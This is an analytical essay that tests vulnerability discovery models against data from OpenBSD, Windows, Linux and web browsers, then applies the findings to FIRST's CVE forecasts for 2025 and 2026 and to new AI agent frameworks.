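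Suppose a model predicts gaps that average 20 days and follow an exponential distribution. A real gap of 5 days gives u = 0.22, a gap of 20 days gives 0.63 and a gap of 60 days gives 0.95. If the model is well calibrated, the u values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half fall below 0.5 and three quarters below 0.75. If real gaps average 40 days, only half of the u values fall below 0.75.

The u-plot graphs the share of u values below each level. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line, and the largest vertical distance from that line measures the bias. In the example the distance is 0.25. The best of Ozment's three successful models, Musa's logarithmic, had a distance of 0.12. That is good, since even a perfect model would average about 0.11 by chance with 60 predictions.

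A u-plot can miss errors that cancel out, for example if a model predicts gaps that are too short at first and too long later. A companion test, the y-plot, checks for such trends. Both tests cover only predictions of the next discovery, so a model can pass them and still be wrong about the total number of flaws or the rate five years ahead.

According to Musa's model, the discovery rate in OpenBSD 2.2 had fallen from 0.059 to 0.031 a day over the 54 months, and the next discovery would take 42.5 days on average. The other two successful models gave 33 and 34 days. (A rate of 0.031 a day would itself imply about 32 days, so the 42.5 sits oddly with the rest of the output.)

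Musa's model also gave a "purification level" of 58.4 percent, an estimate of the share of flaws already found. The level would be 100 percent for a program with no vulnerabilities. This estimate needs more caution than the waiting time, because the model's logarithmic formula has no ceiling and so doesn't imply a total number of flaws. Another successful model gave a level of 50.5 percent.

### Is there a trend at all?

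The successful models all describe a falling discovery rate, so Ozment checked separately whether the rate had fallen. He used the Laplace test, as Rescorla had. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate, their average date should be close to the middle of the study. If the rate is falling, more of them come early and the average date is earlier. For n discoveries with average date m in a study of length T, the test statistic is

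L = (m − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

An L below −1.96 indicates a decline at the 95 percent confidence level. With 68 discoveries over 54 months, the expected average date is month 27 and the denominator is about 1.9 months, so the average has to fall before about month 23.3 to indicate a decline. Ozment's yearly counts put it near month 24, which gives an L of roughly −1.5. He couldn't rule out a constant rate and called his results inconclusive. He suspected that many more people were looking for vulnerabilities in 2002 than in 1997, which would hide a real decline.

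*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) covers a longer period, from version 2.3 in May 1998 to November 2005. In the three and a half years after May 2002, when the earlier record stopped, developers repaired 29 flaws that had been in the code since version 2.3 or before. That is one every 44 days, very close to the 42.5 days from Musa's model. At the average rate of the first 54 months, one every 24 days, they would have repaired about 53. The comparison is rough because the two studies start from slightly different versions, but the modeled decline seems to have been real.

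### OpenBSD over seven and a half years

Ozment and Schechter counted 140 vulnerabilities, again grouping related ones. Of these, 87 (62 percent) were already in the code when the study began. Old code doesn't seem to have been worse than new code, because at least 61 percent of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first. It took 2.6 years to find half of the 87 old flaws. The true median lifetime must be longer, since the calculation leaves out flaws that nobody had found yet.

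Discoveries of old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Only one of seven models, again Musa's logarithmic, passed the acceptance tests. Under that model, the estimated rate fell from 0.051 discoveries a day to 0.024, or from one every 20 days to one every 42. The model's purification level was 67.6 percent, which is open to the same objection as the earlier 58.4 percent.

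The decline took a long time to become visible. Grouped by release, repairs of old flaws numbered about 16 in the first year, then 11, 24, 7, 14, 4 and 10. A forecaster at the end of the third year would have seen the rate rising. The decline became statistically significant under the Laplace test only by the end of the sixth year. When Ozment and Schechter split the study into eight periods, the uncertainty in each was so large that a straight line, an exponential curve and an S-shaped curve could all fit.

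The size of a code change poorly predicted how many flaws it introduced. Ozment and Schechter compared eight versions that were at least four years old and found a correlation of 0.53 between lines added or altered and vulnerabilities reported within four years. With only eight versions, chance could produce a correlation that strong about 18 percent of the time. Version 2.4 changed 0.42 million lines and introduced 9 reported vulnerabilities, while version 2.9 changed 2.23 million and introduced 4. Version 2.4 added encryption and key-exchange software, which probably attracted more people looking for vulnerabilities, and renamed files inflated the line count for version 2.9.

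Ozment and Schechter had no record of how much effort went into searching for flaws, so they couldn't tell whether reports fell because fewer flaws remained or because people had lost interest in looking. They also didn't count protections that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, so they may have underestimated how much the system's security improved.

The choice of model was unstable too. On the longer record that Ozment used in his dissertation, Musa's model failed. The only two that passed were versions of the Littlewood-Verrall model, which forecast that about 68 and 52 more old flaws would be found over the next ten years. No model passed on all three long OpenBSD data sets. Ozment also warned that a new tool for finding vulnerabilities could quickly make such estimates obsolete, and AI systems that search code are such tools.

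### Windows and Red Hat

Alhazmi and Malaiya reported much better fits than Rescorla had. They used a chi-square test to assess five models on Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2. The test sums the squared differences between the observed and predicted counts, each divided by the predicted count. The P-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least that large. They rejected any model with a P-value below 0.05.

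Only their logistic model fitted Windows 95, whose reports had clearly leveled off. The fit had a P-value of 0.999999. For Red Hat 6.2 and Windows XP, every model except Anderson's thermodynamic one fitted, with P-values above 0.9. By the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra constants, the logistic model was best for Windows 95 and Red Hat, and Rescorla's quadratic was best for Windows XP.

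These P-values overstate the evidence. Rescorla fitted the number of new reports per quarter, while Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted running totals. The chi-square test assumes that the points scatter independently around the fitted curve, but running totals don't, because each month's total includes all the earlier months' reports.

A good fit also gave little indication of how many vulnerabilities would eventually appear. For Windows XP, the exponential and logistic models both passed the goodness-of-fit test easily, with P-values of 0.955 and 0.918, but the exponential model predicted an eventual total of 5,629 and the logistic model predicted 107.5. The exponential model gave almost the same total for all three systems, which suggests that the data hardly constrained that estimate.

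The fitted models can be tested against later counts. Colorado State University (2006), where Alhazmi and Malaiya worked, published updated counts in June 2006, and the lecture slides *Quantitative Security* (Malaiya, 2020) list later ones.

| System | Known when fitted | Logistic total | Exponential total | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 50 | 49 | 5,630 (rejected) | 46 (2020 slides) |
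| Red Hat 6.2 | 118 | 125 | 5,630 | 117 (June 2006) |
| Windows XP | 88 | 107.5 | 5,629 | 728 (2020 slides) |

Some later counts are lower than the earlier ones because the sources count differently. The logistic model did well for the two systems that were near the end of their life cycles. For Windows XP, which was a little over three years old, the eventual count was almost seven times the forecast. Colorado State University listed XP among the model's successes because the model had predicted rapid growth and the count had risen from 88 to 173, but 173 was already far above the published ceiling of 107.5.

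The success with Red Hat 6.2 has another possible explanation. Ozment points out that the national database often omits obsolete versions from the list of affected software. The count may therefore stop rising because people have stopped finding flaws, or only because they have stopped checking the old version.

### Prediction errors

Alhazmi and Malaiya recognized that a close fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast, and tested prediction in a separate paper. At each point in a system's history, they fitted the model to the data available by then, predicted the final count and compared the prediction with the number known at the end of the study. Ozment's dissertation gives the average size of the error as a percentage of that number.

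| System | Straight line | Logistic | Constrained logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 98 | 29.1% | 43.8% | 20.1% |
| Windows 2000 | 4.6% | 29.2% | 16.8% |
| Red Hat 7.1 | 19.2% | 37.9% | 15.4% |

The ordinary logistic model did worse than a straight line on all three systems. For Windows 98, it underestimated the final vulnerability count throughout. The constrained version used experience with earlier releases, including their known vulnerability densities, to discard extreme estimates. For these systems, the constraint limited the length of the curve's steep middle phase, which lasts 2.63/AB months in the model's notation. This constraint cut the error by 40% to 60%. A straight line was still the most accurate for Windows 2000, whose vulnerability count had not yet begun to level off.

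Forecasts beyond the end of the data were less successful. The Register's *Researchers look to predict software flaws* (2006) reports that a paper from January 2006 predicted Windows 98 would level off between 45 and 75 vulnerabilities. The count was 66 at the time and reached 91 by July. The predicted range for Windows 2000 was 294 to 490, and the July count was 305, just above the lower limit. Two weeks earlier, Colorado State University gave the range as 294 to 410 and the count as 250. Malaiya's later slides list 508 vulnerabilities for Windows 2000, above both upper limits.

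Malaiya's slides also include a case that the simplest model fits well. Four Windows releases combined had about 500 vulnerabilities between July 1998 and July 2009, arriving at a nearly steady 45 a year, as his argument about continually changing code would suggest. Agent frameworks also change continually, so a constant rate may eventually describe them better than a curve with a ceiling, although Windows already had an enormous and fairly stable user base in 1998.

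### The first months after release

Fits like these can help a maintainer plan for a system that has been in use for years, as long as the amount of searching for vulnerabilities doesn't change abruptly. They are much less informative about a product's first months, partly because the OpenBSD records don't begin with new code. OpenBSD split from the older NetBSD in 1996, and its developers carried out a long audit and quietly fixed many vulnerabilities before version 2.2.

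Even so, the models that passed don't match the early part of the record, because they start at their highest rate and decline from there. Ozment's trend analysis showed discoveries speeding up at first, probably because the number of users and the variety of uses grew after release. He thought an S-shaped model might be more suitable, but none passed his tests on the 54-month data. In the later study, people found 5 old flaws in the first six months after version 2.3 and 11 in the next six.

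*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* describes a similar pattern, called the honeymoon effect. The wait for a product's first newly discovered vulnerability is considerably longer than the average wait between the first and second, or between the second and third. A forecaster who treats a quiet first month as normal will therefore tend to predict too few reports. The wait for the first vulnerability appears to predict how quickly later ones are discovered, which would be useful for a new framework if the relationship holds there.

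A short record also has too few discoveries to reveal a decline. If the discovery rate falls steadily by about half over the study period, as it did in OpenBSD, the Laplace test needs roughly 90 discoveries to have a 50% chance of detecting the decline. A heavily publicized agent framework could receive 90 reports within weeks, but a decline in reports over so short a period could easily reflect fading publicity.

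Seasonal patterns can also distort a short record. In Malaiya's slides, 51 of the 258 Windows NT vulnerabilities from 1995 to 2007 appeared in December and 42 in January, compared with an average of 21.5 per calendar month. Database maintenance may explain some of this, since Rescorla noticed a large batch dated December 31, 1999, and attributed it to an end-of-year cleanup. Such peaks average out over ten years, but the first three months of data for a framework released in November could show a surge and a collapse unrelated to its code.

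The constraint that improved Alhazmi and Malaiya's predictions also depends on earlier versions with long histories, which a new framework lacks.

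## Browsers: predicting months the model has not seen

A curve with enough adjustable constants can pass through any set of points, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve will be right next month. Suppose a product's running total of reported vulnerabilities is 5, 9, 16, 20, 27 and 31 over its first six months. A fifth-degree polynomial has six constants and passes through all six points, but it predicts a total of −10 for month seven. A straight line fitted to the same points misses every one, by up to about one report, and predicts 37.

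An out-of-sample test exposes this kind of error because the analyst fits the model to the early months only and scores it on the later ones. Nguyen and Massacci complained that earlier studies had usually fitted the whole record at once, and that no one independent of the models' proposers had tested them. They chose web browsers for a stricter test.

### Eight models and 30 releases

Nguyen and Massacci used 12 releases of Chrome, eight of Firefox, and five each of Internet Explorer and Safari. They applied up to five counting rules to each release, which gave 96 data sets. They then cut each data set into samples covering the first six months after release, the first seven months, and so on up to the middle of 2012. Internet Explorer 4.0 was 182 months old by then, so each of its data sets supplied 177 samples. They fitted eight models (linear, exponential, quadratic, logarithmic, thermodynamic,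 logistic, Weibull and folded) to each of the 4,063 samples, which produced 32,504 curves.

These numbers make the evidence look larger than it is. A sample that ends in month 30 includes all of the sample that ends in month 29, and the data sets for one release mostly describe the same flaws.

To score a model's quality, Nguyen and Massacci ran a chi-square test on every fit. They called a fit good if the P-value was at least 0.80, rejected it if the P-value was below 0.05, and called anything in between inconclusive. A model's quality is the share of its fits that are good, plus half the share that are inconclusive. On 3,895 samples, the logistic model had 1,526 good fits and 1,463 inconclusive ones, and failed on the other 906:

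(1,526 + 0.5 × 1,463) / 3,895 = 0.58

Counting the inconclusive fits as failures lowers the score to 0.39, and counting them as successes raises it to 0.77. Nguyen and Massacci note that people who propose models usually count them as successes.

Nguyen and Massacci rejected any model that scored below 0.5, but that threshold has no clear meaning. If the chi-square test worked as intended, a correct model's P-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fifth of its fits would then be good and three quarters inconclusive, giving a score of 0.575, which is only just above the threshold. The test doesn't work as intended here because they applied it to running totals, as Alhazmi and Malaiya had done for operating systems. The scores are better for ranking the models than for deciding whether any is good enough.

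Anderson's thermodynamic model and Rescorla's quadratic stayed below 0.5 at every age, and Nguyen and Massacci rejected both. On each release's longest record from the US National Vulnerability Database, the thermodynamic model failed about 90 percent of the time and the quadratic about 70 percent. The other six models passed during a release's first 12 months, when the straight line and the logistic looked best. The exponential model dropped below 0.5 soon after month 15, and the straight line and the logarithmic model dropped below it shortly before month 36. The three S-shaped models (logistic, Weibull and folded) stayed above it until about month 48.

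No model described old releases well. Researchers had stopped looking for flaws in Firefox 2.0, for example, and new entries for it were a by-product of work on later versions.

### How quickly the forecasts fail

These quality scores come from refitting each model every month, so they don't test prediction. To test prediction, Nguyen and Massacci fitted a curve at one month, left it unchanged, and ran the same test against the longer records available one month later, two months later and so on. They combined the monthly scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.64. If any score is zero, the result is zero.

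This test is only partly out-of-sample. A curve fitted to 12 months and tested at month 15 is scored on all 15 months, including the 12 that were used to fit it. The average also includes the score from the month of fitting. Both choices make the models' predictions look more accurate than they are, especially over short horizons.

Even so, the forecasts got worse quickly. The table lists the models that Nguyen and Massacci considered adequate for each release age and forecast length.

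| Forecast length | Release 6–12 months old | 12–24 months old | 24–36 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Linear, logistic, logarithmic | Linear and S-shaped | S-shaped |
| 6 months | Linear | Linear, with S-shaped from about month 18 | S-shaped |
| 12 months | None clearly; linear is borderline | Logistic from about month 18 | S-shaped |
| 24 months | None | None | None |

Nguyen and Massacci recommend a straight line for a release's first 12 months and the logistic model from month 13 to month 36. They repeat this advice in the journal version of their study, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014). For full-year forecasts of a young release, though, the line only did less badly than the other models, and its score was not significantly different from 0.5.

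They attribute the line's success to linear discovery in young browsers. Another reason is that a line, unlike the logistic model, doesn't require estimating a ceiling from early data. A short piece of almost any smooth curve is also nearly straight, so a line can forecast three months well even if it would be badly wrong over five years.

The results transfer only partly to agent frameworks. Nguyen and Massacci warn that their conclusions may not hold outside browsers. Their youngest samples were six months old, so the study provides no evidence about forecasts made after a few weeks. Most of the releases were also new versions of established products, whose users and the people looking for flaws moved over from the previous version. Forecasting with a straight line means assuming that the coming months will resemble the recent ones, which is a reasonable guess for Firefox 3.5 but a poor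 one for a framework whose user base has just multiplied.

### Counting rules and pooled versions

The Firefox 13 memory flaw appears as one vendor advisory, three bug reports and three CVEs, and the choice of which to count can change which model passes the chi-square test as well as the size of the forecast. If every count triples and the curve triples with it, the chi-square statistic also triples, even though the shape of the data is the same. Suppose a curve fitted to 12 months of advisories has a statistic of 6.9. Under Nguyen and Massacci's rules the P-value is about 0.81, a good fit. If each advisory corresponds to three CVEs, the same curve scaled up to the CVE count has a statistic of 20.7 and a P-value of about 0.04, so the model fails.

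Nguyen and Massacci guard against this by using five Firefox data sets. Three count entries in the national database: all those that name the release, those that a Mozilla bug report confirms, and those that a Mozilla advisory confirms. The other two count the underlying bug reports. *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (2026), a later study of a desktop operating system built for security, illustrates why such checks matter. The leading descriptive model there is an S-shaped reliability curve by Yamada for yearly advisories, but the logistic for individual vulnerability events.

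Counts also depend on whether versions of a product are kept separate. Nguyen and Massacci plotted Firefox 1.0, Firefox 1.5 and the two combined, and the combined curve showed a trend that neither version had alone. Suppose each release of a product gets 5 reports in its first quarter, 20 in its second, 5 in its third and none afterward, and a new release appears every quarter. From the third quarter on, the combined count is a steady 30 a quarter. An analyst who saw only that count might conclude that the flaws never run out, although reports for each release stop within nine months.

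The steady count of 30 reports is misleading as evidence about how code ages, but it could be the figure a maintainer needs, since somebody has to answer every report. The count would stay at 30 only while new releases kept coming at the same pace and with the same number of flaws.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Some Guidelines for Risk Assessment of Vulnerability Discovery Processes*, Movahedi (2019) first pooled all versions of each of eight products, then grouped only consecutive versions that shared more than 70 percent of their reported vulnerabilities. Separating versions sometimes reduced the prediction error a lot. The best model's average error was 13 percent for Linux as a whole and 4 percent for the Linux kernel alone. For Chrome, it was 21 percent with all versions pooled, 2 percent for versions 0 to 2, and 25 percent for versions 3 and 4. The best model often changed with the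 grouping, and Movahedi found that a good fit didn't guarantee a good prediction.

### Nine curves against a neural network

Movahedi, Cukier and Gashi (2019), in *Vulnerability Prediction Capability*, ran a cleaner out-of-sample test. They collected the vulnerabilities of Windows, Mac, Linux, Cisco's IOS, Internet Explorer, Safari, Firefox and Chrome, pooling all versions of each. They dated each vulnerability by its earliest appearance in any of several public databases and counted the running total every 30 days. They then fitted nine discovery models to everything reported before 2016 and, without refitting, compared the predictions with the actual totals through 2018.

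As an alternative, Movahedi and colleagues used a neural network, a program that learns a numerical relationship from examples. It took the totals from several earlier periods as inputs and predicted the total for the next one. Between the inputs and the output was a single layer of up to 50 nodes, each of which applied a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so the network has no built-in assumptions about learning phases or depletion. To limit overfitting, the researchers held back part of the pre-2016 data and used it to decide when to stop training.

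The average error is the typical difference between the predicted and actual totals, as a percentage of the actual total. The table gives it for the network and for the best discovery model that passed a goodness-of-fit test on the earlier data. As a rough benchmark, the last column gives the error from predicting no new vulnerabilities for three years. This is calculated from the published totals, assuming reports arrived evenly.

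| Product | Best discovery model | Its error | Network's error | Error if predicting no new reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Power law | 3.7% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Mac | Power law | 7.4% | 2.1% | 16% |
| Cisco IOS | Gamma | 1.8% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Linux | Exponential | 19.0% | 4.1% | 27% |
| Internet Explorer | Folded | 14.1% | 6.6% | 17% |
| Safari | Power law | 3.0% | 2.7% | 16% |
| Firefox | Folded | 4.9% | 3.7% | 14% |
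| Chrome | Gamma | 28.1% | 3.3% | 20% |

(The power law is a curve that grows as a power of time, and the gamma model is an S-shaped curve that can lean to one side.)

The network had the smallest error for all eight products, though for Cisco IOS and Safari the margin was tiny. The best curve for Chrome did worse than a prediction of no new vulnerabilities. This can happen because a fitted curve doesn't have to pass through the last known total, so it can start the forecast period too low.

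The goodness-of-fit test removed some of the most accurate forecasts. For Chrome, Rescorla's quadratic failed the test decisively but had an error of 7.7 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for the best model that passed. For Mac, the exponential model failed but had an error of 2.4 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for the power law.

The straight line, which did best on young browser releases, failed the fit test for seven of the eight products and had errors from 10 to 44 percent. Here the data covered up to two decades, during which the rate of new reports rose greatly. For all eight products, the six-month average of new reports peaked after 2015. A line fitted to the whole history gives the slow early years as much weight as the recent ones.

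Movahedi and colleagues also measured bias, the average error with its sign kept, so that overestimates and underestimates of the true total cancel out. All nine discovery models underestimated the total for Linux. The network's bias was smaller than the best discovery models' for every product except Cisco IOS, where the gamma model's was only 0.1 percent. The network's forecasts were still too low on average for six products. For Internet Explorer, its bias was as large as its average error ignoring sign, so its forecasts must have been too low in essentially every period. They fell short by about 100 reports, more than six months' worth at the average pace.

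Percentage error is a weak measure of accuracy for forecasts of cumulative totals. An error of 3 percent sounds small because it is a percentage of all the vulnerabilities ever reported. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) objects to such forecasts because their percentage errors are not comparable over time. Windows had about 2,500 reports before 2016 and gained about 26 every 30 days afterward, so an error of 2.6 percent, or around 77 reports, equals nearly three months of new ones.

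The network and the curves may also not have done the same task. The curves predicted three years ahead from the end of 2015, whereas Movahedi and colleagues describe the network as forecasting one step ahead from past observations. If those observations included the actual totals from 2016 onward, the network had data the curves lacked, and repeating the previous period's total would have beaten it, with average errors of only about 0.8 to 1.7 percent. If the network instead fed its own predictions back in for three years, the comparison is fair and the result is impressive.

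The choice among discovery models was not stable either. Movahedi's dissertation reports an earlier run that used eight of the nine curves, trained on data from before 2015 and tested on 2015 to 2017. The network again came first for every product, but the best discovery model differed between the two runs for four of the eight products. In the earlier run, the exponential model passed the fit test for Mac and gave the best forecast of any curve, but it failed the test with the later cutoff.

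The network would probably lose its advantage on a new framework, which has only a few months of data. Even Chrome, the youngest product in the comparison, had more than seven years of history before the test began. Six months of history gives six monthly totals, so a network that predicts each total from the previous three would have three examples to learn from. Even with only two hidden nodes, it would have 11 weights to set, and no data would be left to test it on. Daily counts would provide more points, but Nguyen and Massacci avoided daily and weekly counts because random fluctuation dominates them. Movahedi decided there were too few exploited vulnerabilities to train the network on them alone, even though Windows had 748.

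A network trained on the early months of many older products might do better, since it could learn how young software usually behaves. That would require comparable histories for those products, and forecasters would still have to assume that agent frameworks resemble them.

None of these scores measures calibration, because each tests a single predicted curve rather than a range. A maintainer deciding how many people to keep in reserve needs the range as much as the central estimate.

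### The honeymoon

The tests above all start after a product has built up some history. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* focuses on the time between a release and the first few vulnerabilities. Sandy Clark, Stefan Frei, Matt Blaze and Jonathan Smith collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular software packages and more than 30,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008. They kept only those vulnerabilities with a demonstrated practical exploit.

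A release counted as having a honeymoon if the wait for its first vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. This was true of 431 of the 700 releases, or 62 percent. The median wait for the first vulnerability was 110 days, and waits ranged from one day to more than three years. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and for major releases it was 1.8.

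The right baseline is a product whose vulnerabilities appear at a constant average rate from the day of release. For such a product, the first wait is longer than the second in 50 percent of cases, and the median ratio is 1. The observed share was 62 percent. Chance would be very unlikely to produce that gap if the 700 releases were independent, but many were successive versions of the same package and shared flaws. The yearly share ranged from 49 percent in 2004 to 71 percent in 2002.

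Still, a model whose discovery rate is highest at release predicts the opposite, that the first wait will usually be shorter than the second. The researchers offer several explanations. The second flaw may resemble the first, tools built to find the first may make the next one easier to find, or news of the first may attract other people to the product.

Old code shortened the honeymoon period. Of the first vulnerabilities found in new releases, 77 percent also affected earlier versions, so they had gone unreported through at least one release. The median ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to the release as when it was inherited.

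Some releases also shipped with a flaw that was already public. Counting these flaws cut the median wait from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0, the value for a constant rate. The honeymoon is therefore a delay before someone finds a new flaw, and users cannot rely on it for safety because an old exploit may work on the first day.

### Rapid releases in Firefox

In June 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version of Firefox every six weeks. Three of the same researchers used the new schedule to study what happens when code changes too often to become familiar. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) traced 617 vulnerabilities disclosed after the switch. Each rapid release added an average of 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000. For large organizations, Mozilla also maintained slower "extended support" versions that received mainly security fixes, so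 the researchers could compare two versions of the same browser.

Over the period when both kinds existed, 465 vulnerabilities affected the rapid releases and 420 affected the extended versions, a much smaller difference than we would expect if new code brought many easily found flaws. All 420 also affected the rapid releases. Of the 45 that affected only the rapid releases, 5 came from code that was new in the current release. On average, about 97 percent of the vulnerabilities affecting a rapid release were in code older than that release.

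Clark and colleagues conclude that frequent change protects Firefox, because attackers must keep relearning the code. The figures fit that explanation, but they could also arise because the six weeks between releases is a short time to find a flaw. If every flaw had the same chance of discovery each week and half took at least 2.6 years to find, as with OpenBSD's old flaws, only about 3 percent of a release's new flaws would be found before the next release replaced it. Most reports would then concern old code even if nobody needed time to learn the new code.

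Other figures suggest the opposite. About 16 percent of the 617 vulnerabilities originated in rapid-release code, and 41.5 percent of those were disclosed while the version that introduced them was still current, a large share for a six-week window. Outsiders also had up to 18 weeks to study new code before its release, because it was public while Mozilla developed, stabilized and tested it.

The average number of vulnerabilities disclosed per six weeks rose from 22 before the switch to 30 afterward. Several of the later periods in the published table are much shorter than six weeks, so the true increase was probably larger. Clark and colleagues don't attribute the increase to the new release schedule, because most of the flaws were in old code. It could reflect more searching for flaws, which they did not measure. For someone forecasting reports, the size of the change matters more than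 its cause. A forecast of 22 per period, made from two years of data, would have been too low by more than a quarter of the eventual count.

### Whether agent frameworks get a delay

Much of a new agent framework's own code is unfamiliar, which should lengthen the honeymoon. Reused components and sudden popularity should shorten both the honeymoon and the logistic model's learning phase. Connections to shells, files and chat applications also make familiar kinds of mistakes more likely. Automated tools that can read a whole codebase reduce the time needed to learn it, and the honeymoon data may not reflect this because they end in 2008.

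Even measuring the delay is difficult. A project may sit in a public repository for months before anyone notices it, so a long wait for the first advisory may show only that nobody was looking. In that case, it is better to measure from the date the framework became popular than from its release. The delay also depends on which reports are counted. Clark, Frei, Blaze and Smith counted only flaws with a demonstrated exploit, while a framework's maintainers may publish advisories for flaws that nobody has shown how to exploit. The first advisory could therefore come well before the first flaw that Clark and colleagues would have counted.

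A quiet first month is weak evidence of a low rate, even without a honeymoon. If reports arrive independently at a constant rate, a month with none is still consistent with rates of up to about three a month at the 95 percent level. If there is a honeymoon, the median wait of 110 days is little help in predicting when it will end, because individual waits ranged from a day to more than three years.

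There is also little reason to expect a honeymoon period before prompt injection attacks begin. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page needs to know how language models respond to text and roughly what the agent can do, but doesn't have to study the framework's code. Wording that worked against an older framework may work against a new one on the day it comes out, particularly if both use the same model.

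## Forecasts published in advance

In the tests on operating systems and browsers, the researchers nearly always had the outcomes before they ran their models. They could therefore choose, even unintentionally, a cutoff date or counting rule that made a model look more accurate. This is much harder when the forecast is published before the outcome is known. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of more than 800 teams that deal with security breaches, publishes a yearly forecast of the number of new CVEs.

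The forecast covers reported flaws across all software, so it gives no figure for any single product. It does show how well people can predict reports with many years of data, and what happened in 2026 when the amount of searching for flaws changed.

### FIRST's method and its 2025 result

FIRST (2026) uses past CVE records and publication trends from the US National Vulnerability Database and from MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CVE list. *Vulnerability Forecasting* compares methods for forecasting from such data. The simplest repeat last year's total or average the totals of the last few years. More complex ones include neural networks and ARIMA, which predicts each value from earlier values and earlier forecast errors.

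Two other methods in that paper use the way CVE numbers are issued. One estimates the total from the highest number seen so far. If k numbers have appeared and the highest is m, the standard estimate is

m + m/k − 1

If five numbers are published and the highest is 60, the estimate is 71. The typical gap between published numbers is about m/k, the highest number divided by how many are published, so the formula adds about one gap to the highest number. The other method estimates how many flaws enter MITRE's database in a period and multiplies that by the share that become public within a set time. If 5,000 flaws enter in a month and 60 percent become public within that time, the forecast is 3,000.

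FIRST (2025) predicted 45,505 CVEs for 2025, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) gives a final total of 49,972, which is 28 below the top of the range. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives a lower total of 48,185. The forecast was too low by 9 percent on the first count and 6 percent on the second. FIRST reports an average error of 7.48 percent for its yearly predictions, which is between the two.

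*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security vendor TrendAI, lists 40,844 CVEs for 2024. A forecast of no growth from 2024 to 2025 would have been off by 15 to 18 percent, roughly twice FIRST's error or more.

FIRST also makes quarterly forecasts, but its volunteer team lacked the time to produce one for the third quarter of 2025 and apologized in the organization's news feed (FIRST, 2026). Any score of these forecasts covers only those that the team issued.

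### A much wider interval for 2026

In February 2026, FIRST predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. It called totals of 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible". The interval is almost ten times as wide as the 2025 range because FIRST switched to a model designed to capture the spread of possible outcomes. The good score for 2025 is therefore little evidence of the new method's accuracy.

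Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, told Computer Weekly that the new method allows asymmetric intervals because a rise was more likely than a fall. The interval is asymmetric in counts but symmetric in ratios, since the upper limit is 1.98 times the median and the median is 1.98 times the lower limit. That is the pattern of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve. Ninety percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation here is ln(1.98)/1.645, or 0.415. If the forecast does have this shape, the chance of a total below 50,000 was

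Φ[(ln 50,000 − ln 59,427) / 0.415] ≈ 0.34

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. FIRST announced that 2026 "will be the first year to exceed 50,000", yet its own interval implies about a one in three chance that it wouldn't. The same calculation gives a chance of roughly 10 percent for a total above 100,000.

FIRST described the longer outlook as continued growth, but the median forecast for 2027 is 51,018, 14 percent below the median for 2026.

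### What the 46.3 percent measures

In June, FIRST raised its 2026 projection from a February median of 59,427 CVEs to about 66,000. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reported that disclosures were running 46.3 percent above the earlier projection, with an excess of 6,420 through April.

Adding the excess so far (6,420) to the old median (59,427) gives 65,847, which also rounds to 66,000, but the match is a coincidence. FIRST did not assume that no more excess would follow. Jerry Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team who wrote the June update with Leverett, published the underlying numbers in May in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026).

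The 46.3 percent figure compares the 20,293 CVEs published from January to April 2026 with a forecast of 13,873. That forecast is part of a yearly total of 43,757, which Gamblin calls the February forecast, although FIRST's published median was 59,427 and 43,757 is lower than the actual total for 2025. Gamblin's monthly breakdown puts 31.7 percent of the yearly total in the first four months. The same share of FIRST's median is about 18,800, so the count through April was only about 8 percent above what the median implied.

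Gamblin's revised total, 65,632, comes from a model refitted to daily counts from January 2020 through April 2026. It includes about 45,300 CVEs for May to December, roughly 15,500 more than the 43,757 baseline had for those months. That averages 5,670 CVEs a month, almost exactly April's 5,660, so the revised forecast includes no further acceleration.

### The count so far

The acceleration continued, with counts from Google's threat researchers rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Gamblin's revised forecast for August was 5,499. The two sources count differently, since Google's January count was 18 percent higher than Gamblin's, but this explains only a small part of the August gap. The year's total passed 66,000 in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

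*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a count of 97,664 on November 14 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. By November 18, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000. The table compares four forecasts with the November 14 count, and the shortfalls can only grow before the year ends.

| Forecast for 2026 | Total | Shortfall by November 14 |
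|---|---|---|
| Gamblin's February baseline | 43,757 | 55% |
| Same as 2025 | 48,150 | 51% |
| FIRST's February median | 59,427 | 39% |
| Revised projection, May and June | 65,632 | 33% |

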